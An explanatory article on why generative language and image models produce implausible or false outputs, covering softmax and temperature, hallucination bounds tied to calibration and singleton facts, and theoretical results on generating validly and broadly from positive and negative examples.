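# Reducing implausible outputs of generative models through training and sampling

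## What counts as an implausible output

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other data resembling the examples its developers trained it on. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on generative models of text, called language models. Many image generators run on diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture remains. Both kinds sometimes produce things that no real source would, such as a sentence that stops making sense halfway through, a reference to a book nobody wrote, or a hand with six fingers. This happens even when the training data contain nothing of the sort. Developers can reduce such outputs by changing the training or by changing how they draw outputs from the trained model.

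### The model as a probability distribution

Mathematically, a generative model is a probability distribution. It assigns a number to every possible text or image, the numbers add up to one, and generating means drawing from the distribution. Nobody could write such a distribution out as a list. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the number of possible texts of a hundred tokens at roughly $10^{470}$, a token being a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. Language models get round this by predicting one token at a time. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

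$$q(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} q(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

A three-token text whose tokens have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 therefore has probability 0.01.

At each step the network computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q(v)=\frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}}$$

The number $\tau$ is the temperature, which equals 1 unless someone changes it when sampling. An exponential is never zero, so every token keeps some probability, however absurd it would be in context. For a small example, take the phrase "chilling a drink using" from *Shades of Zero* (2025), a study of how people and language models treat impossible events. Four of the study's five continuations are "ice", "snow", "fire" and "yesterday"; the fifth, "onto", is ungrammatical. Suppose the first four were the whole vocabulary,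 with invented scores of 4, 2, 0 and −2:

| Temperature | ice | snow | fire | yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.0006% |
| 1 | 86.5% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 23.7% | 8.7% | 3.2% |

Very high temperatures spread probability almost evenly across the words, and very low ones put nearly all of it on "ice". Lowering the temperature gets rid of "yesterday", but it also removes most of the probability of "snow", which is a plausible output.

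Training sets the scores. Write $p$ for the true source of the data. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is the average of minus the log probability that the model gives to real data:

$$H(p,q)=-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)$$

In practice developers average over the training examples, since nobody knows $p$ itself. Cross-entropy differs only by a constant from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far $q$ lies from $p$:

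$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. Exchanging $p$ and $q$ gives a different quantity, which penalizes invalid output more heavily. Suppose real writers finish the phrase with "ice" nine times in ten, with "snow" once in ten, and never otherwise. At temperature 1 the toy model's cross-entropy is 0.345, the lowest possible value is 0.325, and the divergence is the difference, 0.020. "Fire" and "yesterday" contribute no terms to the sum, because $p$ is zero there. Their joint 1.8% raises the divergence only by reducing the probability left for "ice" and "snow".

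This first stage of training, on a large body of text, is called pretraining. Developers usually then fine-tune the network by training it further on selected examples or with a score for whole answers. Fine-tuning changes the network's parameters and therefore $q$. Sampling settings such as the temperature affect only how outputs are drawn, without changing the parameters.

### Three things the word runs together

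Loosely, an implausible output is one that the true source would never or almost never produce. In ordinary use, "implausible" covers nonsense, fluent falsehoods, and outputs that are merely rare.

Nonsense is one kind of implausible output. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) includes a sample from an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. The model was fitted to the *Wall Street Journal* and produced phrases such as "rates of interest stores as Mexico and gram Brazil". Malformed output is also implausible, such as a formula that won't compile because a brace is never closed.

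Some outputs are fluent but false, and their wording doesn't reveal the error. Researchers call confident falsehoods of this kind hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three were wrong. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude gave the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

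"The moons emerge" is a sensible, accurate sentence about the night sky on Mars, but few people need to write it. A useful method removes nonsense and falsehoods while keeping rare, valid sentences like this one. A probability cut-off would be enough if the model always gave such sentences higher probabilities than nonsense and falsehoods.

They don't separate them. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, found that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". Their explanation starts from how text comes about. A writer has a message $m$ in mind and either expresses it grammatically or slips ($g$ records which), so the probability of a string $s$ is a sum over both:

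$$P(s)=\sum_{m,g}P(s\mid m,g)\,P(g\mid m)\,P(m)$$

A model can assign a higher probability to a common message with a grammatical error than to an uncommon message without one. Hu and colleagues pooled grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences and scored them using model probabilities. Even after correcting for length and word frequency, their best score ranked a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. The models got about 80% right on matched pairs, which differ in little besides the error. Probabilities therefore do carry information about grammatical form, but it is clearest when comparing sentences with nearly the same message, and a general cut-off is applied to each sentence without a matched one for comparison.

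A sentence's probability also depends on whether it makes sense. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and altered versions of them. All eight assigned lower probability on average to grammatical absurdities ("cold laptops") than to scrambled word order ("water cold"). Odd but possible endings ("cold tears") did not differ significantly in probability from the scrambled ones in seven models, and were less probable in the eighth. The two groups disagree about whether probabilities reveal grammatical knowledge, but agree that there is no usable cut-off.

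A cut-off also does not reliably separate the impossible from the unlikely. The hardest test in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) pairs a possible sentence containing an unexpected word ("the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer") with an impossible one whose last word fits the topic ("by the brake"). Every model tested scored at or below chance on these pairs. The researchers chose them to be hard, and the models did much better on easier comparisons. But in one family of models ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, no model of any size rose above chance on the hard pairs at any stage of training.

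Across the 70 phrases in *Shades of Zero*, the neural models' mean probabilities fell in the expected order, from ice to snow to fire to yesterday, but individual phrases only mostly followed it. People rated impossible events (fire) and inconceivable ones (yesterday) as about equally unlikely, at 5.0 and 4.2 on a scale of 100. They could still mostly tell the two apart when asked to classify them, so people don't recognise nonsense by likelihood alone.

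All these experiments used open models of at most 70 billion parameters, well short of the strongest systems of late 2026. But some of the problem would remain even in a perfect model of text. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) notes that "a person dying" is more likely to appear in writing than "a person breathing", because people don't bother to report breathing. A model that matched its source exactly would also rate dying as more likely. In Aboulalaâ's words, high probability means "typical, not correct". False statements can also be as probable as true ones. A model with no information about someone's birthday can do no better than give every date, true or false, a probability of about 1/365.

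A model's internal activations may distinguish probable from implausible sentences better than its output probabilities do. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of sentences from different categories, such as probable and impossible, recorded the activations at the final full stop, and averaged the differences between the two. The average defines a direction in the model's activation space, and they classified a new pair by checking which sentence lay further along it. In models with at least two billion parameters, this method matched or beat sentence probability for every pair of categories they tested on new data, sometimes by a wide margin. Results for smaller models were less clear. If models already represent the distinction internally, further training could plausibly build on it.

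### Hard cases

Below, a valid output is one that meets a stated standard. Suppose a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) observes that a researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on factual questions might accept it. The paper's definition therefore requires choosing a reference world and a rule for which source takes priority when sources conflict. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in that world under that rule. Claims can also be unknown. If a document says that Freedonia, the country in a Marx Brothers film, has no capital, the claim that its capital is Freedstadt is false, but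 the claim that its population is two million is unknown. For a novel, the natural reference world is the one the novel has set up so far, so a dragon is an error only if it contradicts the story, for example because it died two chapters earlier.

A true but surprising sentence meets the standard even though models give it a low probability. Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *Unpredictable But Expected*, used test items from reading experiments in which Mary digs a hole with a shovel or a fork, after an introduction describing her as a boring or a surprising person. In all nine models they measured, the "surprising" introduction made odd tools like the fork more probable on average, but the typical tool remained more probable. Human readers, by contrast, tend to find the odd version easier by the end of the sentence. The researchers attribute the models' result to the endless number of odd things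 Mary could dig with. The context makes these more probable as a group, but the added probability is spread across so many that no single one overtakes the shovel. A filter that drops improbable words would therefore work against such a sentence even where it suits the story.

New molecules and theorems are meant to be absent from the training data, so rarity is not a defect. A program can check a proposed molecule for bonding errors, such as a carbon atom with five bonds. Whether a chemist could make the molecule and whether it would work as a drug are separate standards with their own tests. The standard for a theorem is a correct proof, and style is a poor guide to correctness. Hanneke and colleagues imagine a model trained on a mixture of poems by four-year-olds and papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading research journal. Without feedback on errors, the model may produce papers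 that look right but prove nothing. If errors are heavily penalized, it may score best by writing only the poems.

### Validity and coverage

A model that writes only the poems makes no mistakes and has lost half of what it was supposed to learn, so one number cannot grade it. Hanneke and colleagues use two. Let $V$ be the set of valid outputs. Validity is the probability that an output drawn from the model is valid:

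$$\text{validity}=\Pr_{x\sim q}(x\in V)$$

Coverage is how much of what the true source produces the model can also produce. The simplest measure is the probability that an output of the true source is one the model could generate at all, $\Pr_{x\sim p}(q(x)>0)$. For a language model that is useless, because softmax gives every text some probability and the answer is always 100%. A finer measure is a loss, where lower means better coverage:

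$$\text{Loss}(p,q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,\min\!\left(M,\ \log\frac{1}{q(x)}\right)$$

The cap $M$ keeps one missed example from making the loss infinite.

Strings of ten braces, each opening or closing, are a convenient test. Of the 1,024 possible strings, 42 are properly matched. In this example, the true source picks each of those 42 with equal probability, the training data contain ten of them, and $M=10$.

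| Model | Validity | True outputs it can produce | Capped loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replays the ten training strings | 100% | 24% | 8.17 |
| Picks evenly among all 1,024 strings | 4% | 100% | 6.93 |
| Picks evenly among the 42 matched strings | 100% | 100% | 3.74 |
| Picks a matched string 90% of the time, an unmatched one otherwise | 90% | 100% | 3.84 |

Replaying the data trivially gives perfect validity, but Hanneke and colleagues dismiss it as overfitting rather than learning. With real text it covers far less than 24%, since almost no new page already exists word for word in the corpus. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything, an extreme that Kalai and colleagues mention, also avoids every falsehood but covers almost nothing. Sampling evenly from all strings has the opposite problem, because it can produce anything but nearly all of its output is invalid. The bottom row is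 closer to the practical problem, since one output in ten is malformed but the loss is only about 0.1 worse than perfect.

### Where a method can act

Developers can add training examples labelled invalid, such as strings with an unclosed brace. They can also change the loss so that it directly penalizes probability placed on invalid outputs, and not only for lowering the probability of valid ones. After pretraining, they can have the model generate whole outputs, score each one with a reward, and adjust the parameters towards higher scores. They can also leave the parameters unchanged and have the sampler cut off unlikely tokens or forbid, at each step, any token that would break a formal rule. Changing the sampler is enough for the braces, because a few lines of code can determine which brace may come next. No such code exists for the meaning of "PGGB", so the correction has to come mostly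 from training, for instance from a reward that scores "I don't know" above a wrong guess.

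## Why a model fitted to correct data still makes errors

Some false outputs repeat false statements in the training data. But a model trained only on true statements would still produce falsehoods, and Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, worked out roughly how often. Their example is a sentence saying that someone called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A good predictor of text gives such sentences some probability, since people do write them. But nearly every sentence of this kind that a model makes up is false, because the training data doesn't show who ate what. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived a more general result that compares producing valid text with merely recognising it. They published a revised version of this result in the *Nature* paper with the PGGB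 example.

### Recognising valid text

Suppose a finite set of plausible texts consists of valid texts $V$ and errors $E$, and the true source $p$ produces only valid texts. A text is drawn from $p$ with probability 1/2 and uniformly at random from $E$ otherwise. A classifier then labels the text as valid or an error. Its misclassification rate, $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$, is the probability that this label is wrong.

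Any generative model $q$ can do the job of the classifier. Compute the probability $q(x)$ that the model gives to the text, and label the text valid if $q(x)$ is greater than $1/|E|$, one over the number of errors. Write $T$ for the set of texts above this threshold and $\text{err}$ for the probability that the model generates an error, which is one minus its validity. Kalai and colleagues prove that every model satisfies

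$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta,\qquad \delta=|q(T)-p(T)|$$

The last term, $\delta$, is the calibration gap, the difference between how often the model's own outputs land above the threshold and how often real texts do. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and so on for every other percentage. Measuring $\delta$ is a much weaker check than this, because it uses only one threshold.

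The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the errors it accepts. Each appears in the test with probability $1/(2|E|)$, so it adds $1/|E|$ to twice the misclassification rate. The model generates each of these errors with probability greater than $1/|E|$, so together they add at least as much to $\text{err}$ as to twice the misclassification rate.

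Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. Twice their contribution is $p(B)$, the probability that the true source produces a text in the set $B$ below the threshold. The model's own probability for that set, $q(B)$, differs from $p(B)$ by exactly $\delta$, because both distributions add up to one. Valid texts account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of $q(B)$, because there are at most $|V|$ of them, each with probability at most $1/|E|$. The model therefore produces errors in $B$ with probability at least $p(B)-\delta-|V|/|E|$. Adding this to the part above the threshold gives the theorem.

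The strings of ten braces show how the terms trade off. They include 42 valid strings and 982 errors, so $|V|/|E|$ is 4.3%.

| Model | Twice the misclassification rate | Calibration gap | Lower bound on errors | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replays the ten training strings | 76.2% | 76.2% | −4.3% | 0% |
| Picks evenly among all 1,024 strings | 100% | 0% | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| Picks evenly among the 42 matched strings | 0% | 0% | −4.3% | 0% |
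| Picks a matched string 90% of the time | 0% | 10% | −14.3% | 10% |

A negative bound carries no information. The model that picks evenly among all strings is calibrated even though it has learned nothing, and the bound is almost equal to its error rate. The replaying model avoids errors but has a very large gap. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, applies the same check to a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. As a classifier, this model rejects almost every valid text, but its gap is close to one, so the theorem is consistent with it making no errors.

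### Why training closes the gap

The theorem would matter little if trained models had large calibration gaps. Cross-entropy training works against them. Multiply the model's probability for every text in $T$ by a factor $s$, then rescale so that everything adds up to one again. The cross-entropy becomes

$$H(s)=H(1)-p(T)\log s+\log\bigl(1+(s-1)\,q(T)\bigr)$$

The slope of the loss at $s=1$ is $q(T)-p(T)$, which is the calibration gap up to sign. If the gap isn't zero, a small rescaling lowers the loss, so the model has not reached a minimum. In the bottom row of the table, the slope is $0.9-1=-0.1$, so shifting probability towards the matched strings lowers the loss. A network flexible enough to imitate this rescaling should therefore finish training with a small gap.

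The loss in this argument is the average over the true source, not over the training examples. A network that overfits can lower its training loss while the gap grows, as the replaying model does. In practice, pretrained models seem fairly well calibrated. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that its probabilities closely matched how often its answers were correct after pretraining, but matched less closely after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards higher-scoring answers. Kalai and Vempala point out that these tests concern exam answers, whereas their theorem concerns the facts in freely generated text.

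### Facts that appear only once

When the gap is small, the error rate depends on how hard it is to recognise valid texts. A model can learn the rule for matching braces, but birthdays follow no rule, so a classifier can only guess whether a birthday is correct for someone absent from the data.

Kalai and colleagues study an idealised version of this case. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and "I don't know" also counts as valid. The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples $N$. Suppose the training data consist of ten statements of people's birthdays, with three about one person, two about each of two others, and one about each of three more. The singleton rate is then 3/10.

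This fraction is also Alan Turing's estimate of how often the next statement will concern someone new. The reason is that if we remove one of the ten statements at random, there is a 30% chance that the other nine don't mention its subject.

The link to errors comes from a trick in the proof. Training cannot depend on the answers to questions that the data leave unanswered, so Kalai and colleagues imagine drawing those answers only after training has finished. The classifier's verdicts are then already fixed. If it rejects every date for an unseen person, it misses the right one; if it accepts every date, it lets in all the wrong ones. Any mixture of verdicts also gives an expected misclassification rate of one half. Twice one half is one, so the bound on errors is close to the whole share of unseen facts, which the singleton rate estimates. With probability at least 99%,

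$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. For a birthday that is 364, and the second term is only 0.5%. The third term allows for chance in the sample. With a singleton rate of 20% and no calibration gap, it decides whether the theorem has any force:

| Training examples | Finite-sample term | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
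|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | none |
| 100,000 | 32.9% | none |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |

The bound first rises above zero at about 330,000 examples. With fewer examples, a model may well make just as many errors, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it makes any. The paper's informal version, that a singleton rate of 20% means errors on at least 20% of birthday facts, applies to very large training sets.

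The bound is close to the best possible for such sets. Kalai and colleagues construct a perfectly calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen. It abstains on unseen questions as often as the true source does, and otherwise picks a date at random. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most 20.1%, again with 99% probability.

The earlier theorem of Kalai and Vempala has the same central idea but doesn't cover questions or abstention. It assumes that each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, that falsehoods far outnumber facts, and that the training data gives no way to tell which unseen statements are more likely to be true. It also uses a stricter measure of calibration, which groups statements by the probability the model assigns them and compares each group with the true source. At 99% confidence, the theorem's simplest form subtracts 300 times the ratio of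 facts to falsehoods from its lower bound on the error rate. For birthdays that is 300/364, or 82%, so a singleton rate of 20% gives no useful bound, however large the sample. The theorem is better suited to facts like the tuna sandwich, which have an enormous number of false alternatives.

More data may not eliminate singletons. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections with a few very common items and many rare ones, the share of items seen once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents from training data, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton.

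### Rules the model cannot represent

Rarity in the training data doesn't explain fabricated book and article references well. These are among the best-known hallucinations, yet most titles should appear many times because authors advertise their work. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate and leaves room for other causes. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network may simply be worse than a database at storing titles.

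"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, as an example of an unsuitable model. Suppose it must complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…", where the possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind". Its prediction depends only on "out of", so it gives "her mind" the same probability $h$ in both cases. It is wrong with probability $1-h$ on the first sentence and $h$ on the second. If the two sentences are equally common, its error rate is one half for any $h$. No amount of training data changes this, and a longer window needs exponentially more data.

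Modern models use far more than two words of context, but the way they represent text can still cause errors. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D.

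Errors can also occur when a problem is too hard for any computer to solve in reasonable time, such as breaking a code, or when a question is unlike those in the training data. The second cause may lead certain models to answer incorrectly when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier.

### Averages that no source would produce

*Are Hallucinations Bad Estimations?* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that even an ideal model with unlimited data and capacity would hallucinate. Its main argument uses squared error, the average squared distance between a prediction and the true outcome. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes. When the outcomes fall into separate groups, the mean can lie between them, where real outcomes are rare.

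For example, suppose an outcome is equally likely to come from a bell curve centred on −3 or one centred on 3, both with standard deviation 1. A prediction of 0 has the lowest expected squared error, 10. A prediction of 3 is far more plausible but raises the error to 19. Each bell curve has a density of about 0.0044 at 0, compared with 0.4 at its peak. Liu and colleagues call an output a hallucination if its density is below a chosen tolerance in every group. Here the groups are the two bell curves, so 0 is a hallucination for any tolerance above about 0.0044.

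This is a problem for systems that output a single best estimate, but it applies poorly to language models, which draw a sample. If half of all writers would answer "cat" and half "dog", the best distribution under cross-entropy gives each word 50%, and a sample from it is always one of the two. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues extend their result to cross-entropy by treating the list of probabilities itself as the output. That list is an average, but nobody reads it as an answer. A perfect sampler, with $q=p$, makes no errors when the source makes none.

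Their experiments don't fill this gap. They fine-tuned two language models on 600 question-answer pairs and measured how similar the models' answers were in spelling to common wrong answers. The similarity score rose from 0.20 to about 0.25 for the smaller model and from 0.19 to about 0.21 for the larger. Similar spelling is a weak sign that an answer is false, and a few rounds of fine-tuning don't produce an optimal model. The result does show that training loss can fall without the answers becoming more truthful.

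### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Hallucination is inevitable only in a trivial sense. Softmax gives every text some probability, so any language model could in principle produce any falsehood, but the rate is what matters. Kalai and Vempala titled their paper "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", yet they deny that their bound makes hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that avoids it by using a database of questions and answers plus a calculator, and responding "I don't know" to everything else.

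The theorem permits this because it subtracts the calibration gap. In the birthday example, suppose that the true source always gives a date, that 20% of questions concern people absent from the training data, and that the model has learned all the other birthdays.

| Response about an absent person | Error rate | Calibration gap | Added cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random date | 19.9% | 0% | 0 |
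| "I don't know" nine times in ten, otherwise a random date | 2.0% | 18% | 0.46 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 20% | infinite |

The model in the bottom row is "miscalibrated" only in the sense defined above, because it outputs "I don't know" more often than the source does. It is well calibrated in the everyday sense, since it abstains exactly when it has no information. The theorem therefore implies that hallucination is inevitable only if the model must keep imitating the statistics of its source.

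Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data doesn't solve the problem either. A calibrated model learns how often writers give that answer to a question, which has little to do with what is missing from the model's training data.

For arbitrary facts, the error rate and the calibration gap together cannot fall much below the singleton rate. Any penalty that pushes the error rate well below that level must therefore open a calibration gap, which moves the model away from the minimum of the cross-entropy. A somewhat worse cross-entropy is then an expected result of reducing falsehoods, not evidence that the penalty has damaged the model. This tradeoff does not apply to learnable rules. The model that produces unmatched braces 10% of the time would improve both its error rate and its cross-entropy by no longer producing them.

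A penalty also reduces errors only if the model has a valid response to move the probability to. When the trigram model can choose only between "her mind" and "his mind", it is still wrong half the time under any penalty. A chatbot can abstain, but Kalai and colleagues use an experiment on scoring rules to argue that common benchmarks discourage this.

### Tests of the singleton prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory most directly in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. In controlled simulations, they varied the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, which Kalai and Vempala call "monofacts". The hallucination rate started near zero and rose roughly linearly with that share, as the theory predicts.

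Miao and Kearns also tested the trade-off with calibration by giving some training examples extra weight. Upweighting just 312 examples, about 6% of the corpus, could raise miscalibration markedly and in some cases halved the hallucination rate. The effect was strongest where singletons were common, which is where, according to the theorem, there is most to gain. In runs without upweighting, however, they found that hallucination depended more on how miscalibration was spread across the model's confidence levels than on its total amount.

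Evidence from deployed models is mostly anecdotal. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Language models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, which fits the prediction. A proper test would require measuring the singleton rate of a web-sized corpus, and researchers would have to recognise every wording of the same fact to do so.

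## Whether a generator can be both valid and broad

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) raised the question of whether a generator must give up some coverage to avoid errors, even if it has unlimited correct examples to learn from. They used a game that assumes very little about the data or the generator.

### The game

In the game, a language is any infinite set of strings, such as all Python programs that compile. The adversary and the generator both know a possibly infinite list of candidate languages. The adversary secretly picks one of them, the target $K$, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string in $K$ eventually appears. After each step, the generator outputs a string that the adversary hasn't yet revealed. It wins if, from some step onwards, all its outputs belong to $K$. The generator can check whether a string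 belongs to any given candidate, but it doesn't know which candidate is the target, and it is never told whether an output was correct.

In an older version of the game, which Mark Gold introduced in 1967, the learner must identify the target rather than generate from it. Gold showed that this is impossible even for some simple collections, and in 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections allow it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every countable collection, meaning any collection whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on.

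A small example shows how their strategy works and its drawback. Let the strings be the positive integers. The first candidate, $\mathbb{N}$, contains all of them. The remaining candidates are, in order, $L_1, L_2, L_3$ and so on, where $L_n$ contains the numbers from 1 to $n$ and all multiples of $2^n$. For instance, $L_3$ contains 1, 2, 3, 8, 16, 24 and so on.

Suppose the adversary reveals 1, 2 and 3. These numbers fit $\mathbb{N}$, $L_3$ and every later candidate. A generator that always uses the first fitting candidate on the list will use $\mathbb{N}$ forever, because $\mathbb{N}$ contains every positive integer. If the target is $L_3$, this generator may keep producing invalid numbers such as 5.

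Kleinberg and Mullainathan use a more cautious strategy. They call a candidate critical if it fits all the examples and lies inside every earlier candidate that fits. At each step, the generator checks further down the list and outputs a new string from the last critical candidate it finds. After the examples 1, 2 and 3, that candidate is $L_3$, so the output is a multiple of 8. The strategy works because only finitely many candidates come before the target, and the examples eventually rule out every one of these that doesn't contain the whole target. From then on, the target is critical, and any critical candidate after it lies inside it.

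Now suppose that the target is $\mathbb{N}$ and the adversary counts upwards:

| Numbers revealed | Last critical candidate | Possible new outputs | Share of all positive integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | $L_3$ | 8, 16, 24, … | 1 in 8 |
| 1 to 5 | $L_5$ | 32, 64, 96, … | 1 in 32 |
| 1 to 10 | $L_{10}$ | 1,024, 2,048, 3,072, … | 1 in 1,024 |

Every output is valid, but the generator draws on a thinner and thinner part of the target. It can't safely return to $\mathbb{N}$, because the same ten numbers could have come from $L_{10}$. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which a model produces only a few kinds of output. The game's rules don't penalize this narrowing. Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* that a generator of English could win by writing "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on.

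### The price of exact breadth

The theory's name for coverage is breadth. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, define it using the support of a generator, which is the set of strings it produces with positive probability. Let $S$ be the set of training strings. A generator $q$ is consistent if it can produce only new valid strings, and has breadth if it can produce all of them:

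$$\text{consistency: } \operatorname{supp}(q)\subseteq K\setminus S\qquad\qquad \text{breadth: } \operatorname{supp}(q)\supseteq K\setminus S$$

Meeting both conditions means the generator's support is exactly $K\setminus S$. In their main setting, the training strings are drawn independently at random from a source that gives every string in $K$ positive probability, rather than chosen by an adversary.

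Their theorem concerns countable collections whose languages cannot be identified from positive examples, apart from some trivial cases. For each such collection and every algorithm in a large class, there is some target language and source of examples for which the probability of failing to be both consistent and broad does not tend to zero as the data grow. The class contains every algorithm whose generators have a decidable support, meaning that some program can determine whether a generator could ever produce a given string. All token-by-token generators qualify, including language models that cut off unlikely tokens. Without the breadth requirement, an algorithm can be consistent on the same collections, with a failure probability that falls exponentially with the number of examples.

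A follow-up paper, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024), removes the restriction on algorithms and proves that consistency with exact breadth is possible if and only if the collection satisfies Angluin's condition for identification. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) also proves that breadth requires a version of this condition. The condition is that every language $L$ in the collection has a finite "tell-tale" subset $T$, such that no candidate containing $T$ is a proper subset of $L$. In the example, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 are a tell-tale for $L_3$, but $\mathbb{N}$ has none, because any finite set of numbers with largest member $m$ is also contained in $L_m$.

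An adversary can exploit this gap. It reveals 1, 2 and 3 and then multiples of 8, as if the target were $L_3$. A generator with consistency and breadth must at some point be able to produce exactly the unseen members of $L_3$, which do not include 4. The adversary then reveals every missing number up to the largest it has shown, $m$, continues as if the target were $L_m$, and repeats this process. If the generator's possible outputs never match the unseen members of one of these languages, it fails on that language. Otherwise, the adversary eventually reveals every positive integer, so the target is $\mathbb{N}$ and the generator has missed most of it infinitely often.

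Allowing the generator to miss finitely many strings helps with some collections, such as $\mathbb{N}$ together with every set that leaves out exactly one number. It doesn't help in the example, where $L_m$ leaves out infinitely many. According to Kalavasis and colleagues, this weaker requirement also can't be met for the regular languages, a class far simpler than human language. This remains true even if the generator may also produce finitely many invalid strings.

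### What negative examples change

The adversary's trick works only because nothing it reveals can contradict $\mathbb{N}$. A single negative example can rule out $\mathbb{N}$, as when the target is $L_3$ and the generator learns that 4 is invalid.

Gold showed that a learner can identify the target in any countable collection if it eventually sees every string in the domain with a correct label, valid or invalid. The learner guesses the first candidate that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate listed before the target differs from it on at least one string, so that string's label eventually rules the candidate out. Kalavasis and colleagues turned this into a method for generating with consistency and breadth from any countable collection. When the labelled examples are random, the method's probability of failure falls exponentially with the number of examples.

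They see this as theoretical support for training on human feedback after pretraining, but the analogy is loose. The theorem assumes that every invalid string has some chance of appearing with its label, whereas human raters see only a small sample of outputs. The exponential rate also contains constants that depend on the unknown source, so a developer can't use it to work out how many labels to collect.

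### Covering part of the target

Exact breadth is a severe standard, and later work measures how much of the target a generator covers. Put the strings of $K$ in a fixed order, for example by importance, and let $O$ be the set of strings the generator outputs over the whole game. The lower density of $O$ in $K$ is

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{|O\cap\{k_1,\dots,k_n\}|}{n}$$

In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) recount their earlier result that one generator can guarantee a density of 1/2 for every countable collection while making only finitely many errors. Even a generator that knows the target cannot guarantee more, because the adversary can reveal about half the strings first.

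The example shows how taking a few risks can widen coverage. Suppose the generator outputs 6 the first time it has seen all the numbers from 1 to 5, and otherwise takes no risks. If the target is $L_5$, this is an error, but the error doesn't recur because the unbroken run from 1 never gets longer. If the adversary is listing $\mathbb{N}$ in order, a generator that takes the same risk at every new run length produces every number from 2 onwards.

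This density counts everything a generator outputs while it keeps learning, whereas a deployed language model usually stays fixed for months. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore also discuss the density of everything a generator could produce at a single moment. No generator can keep that density above zero for every countable collection. In the example, an adversary that imitates $L_{10}$ for long enough forces a consistent generator to limit its possible outputs to at most one number in 1,024, and the adversary can then switch to an even sparser language.

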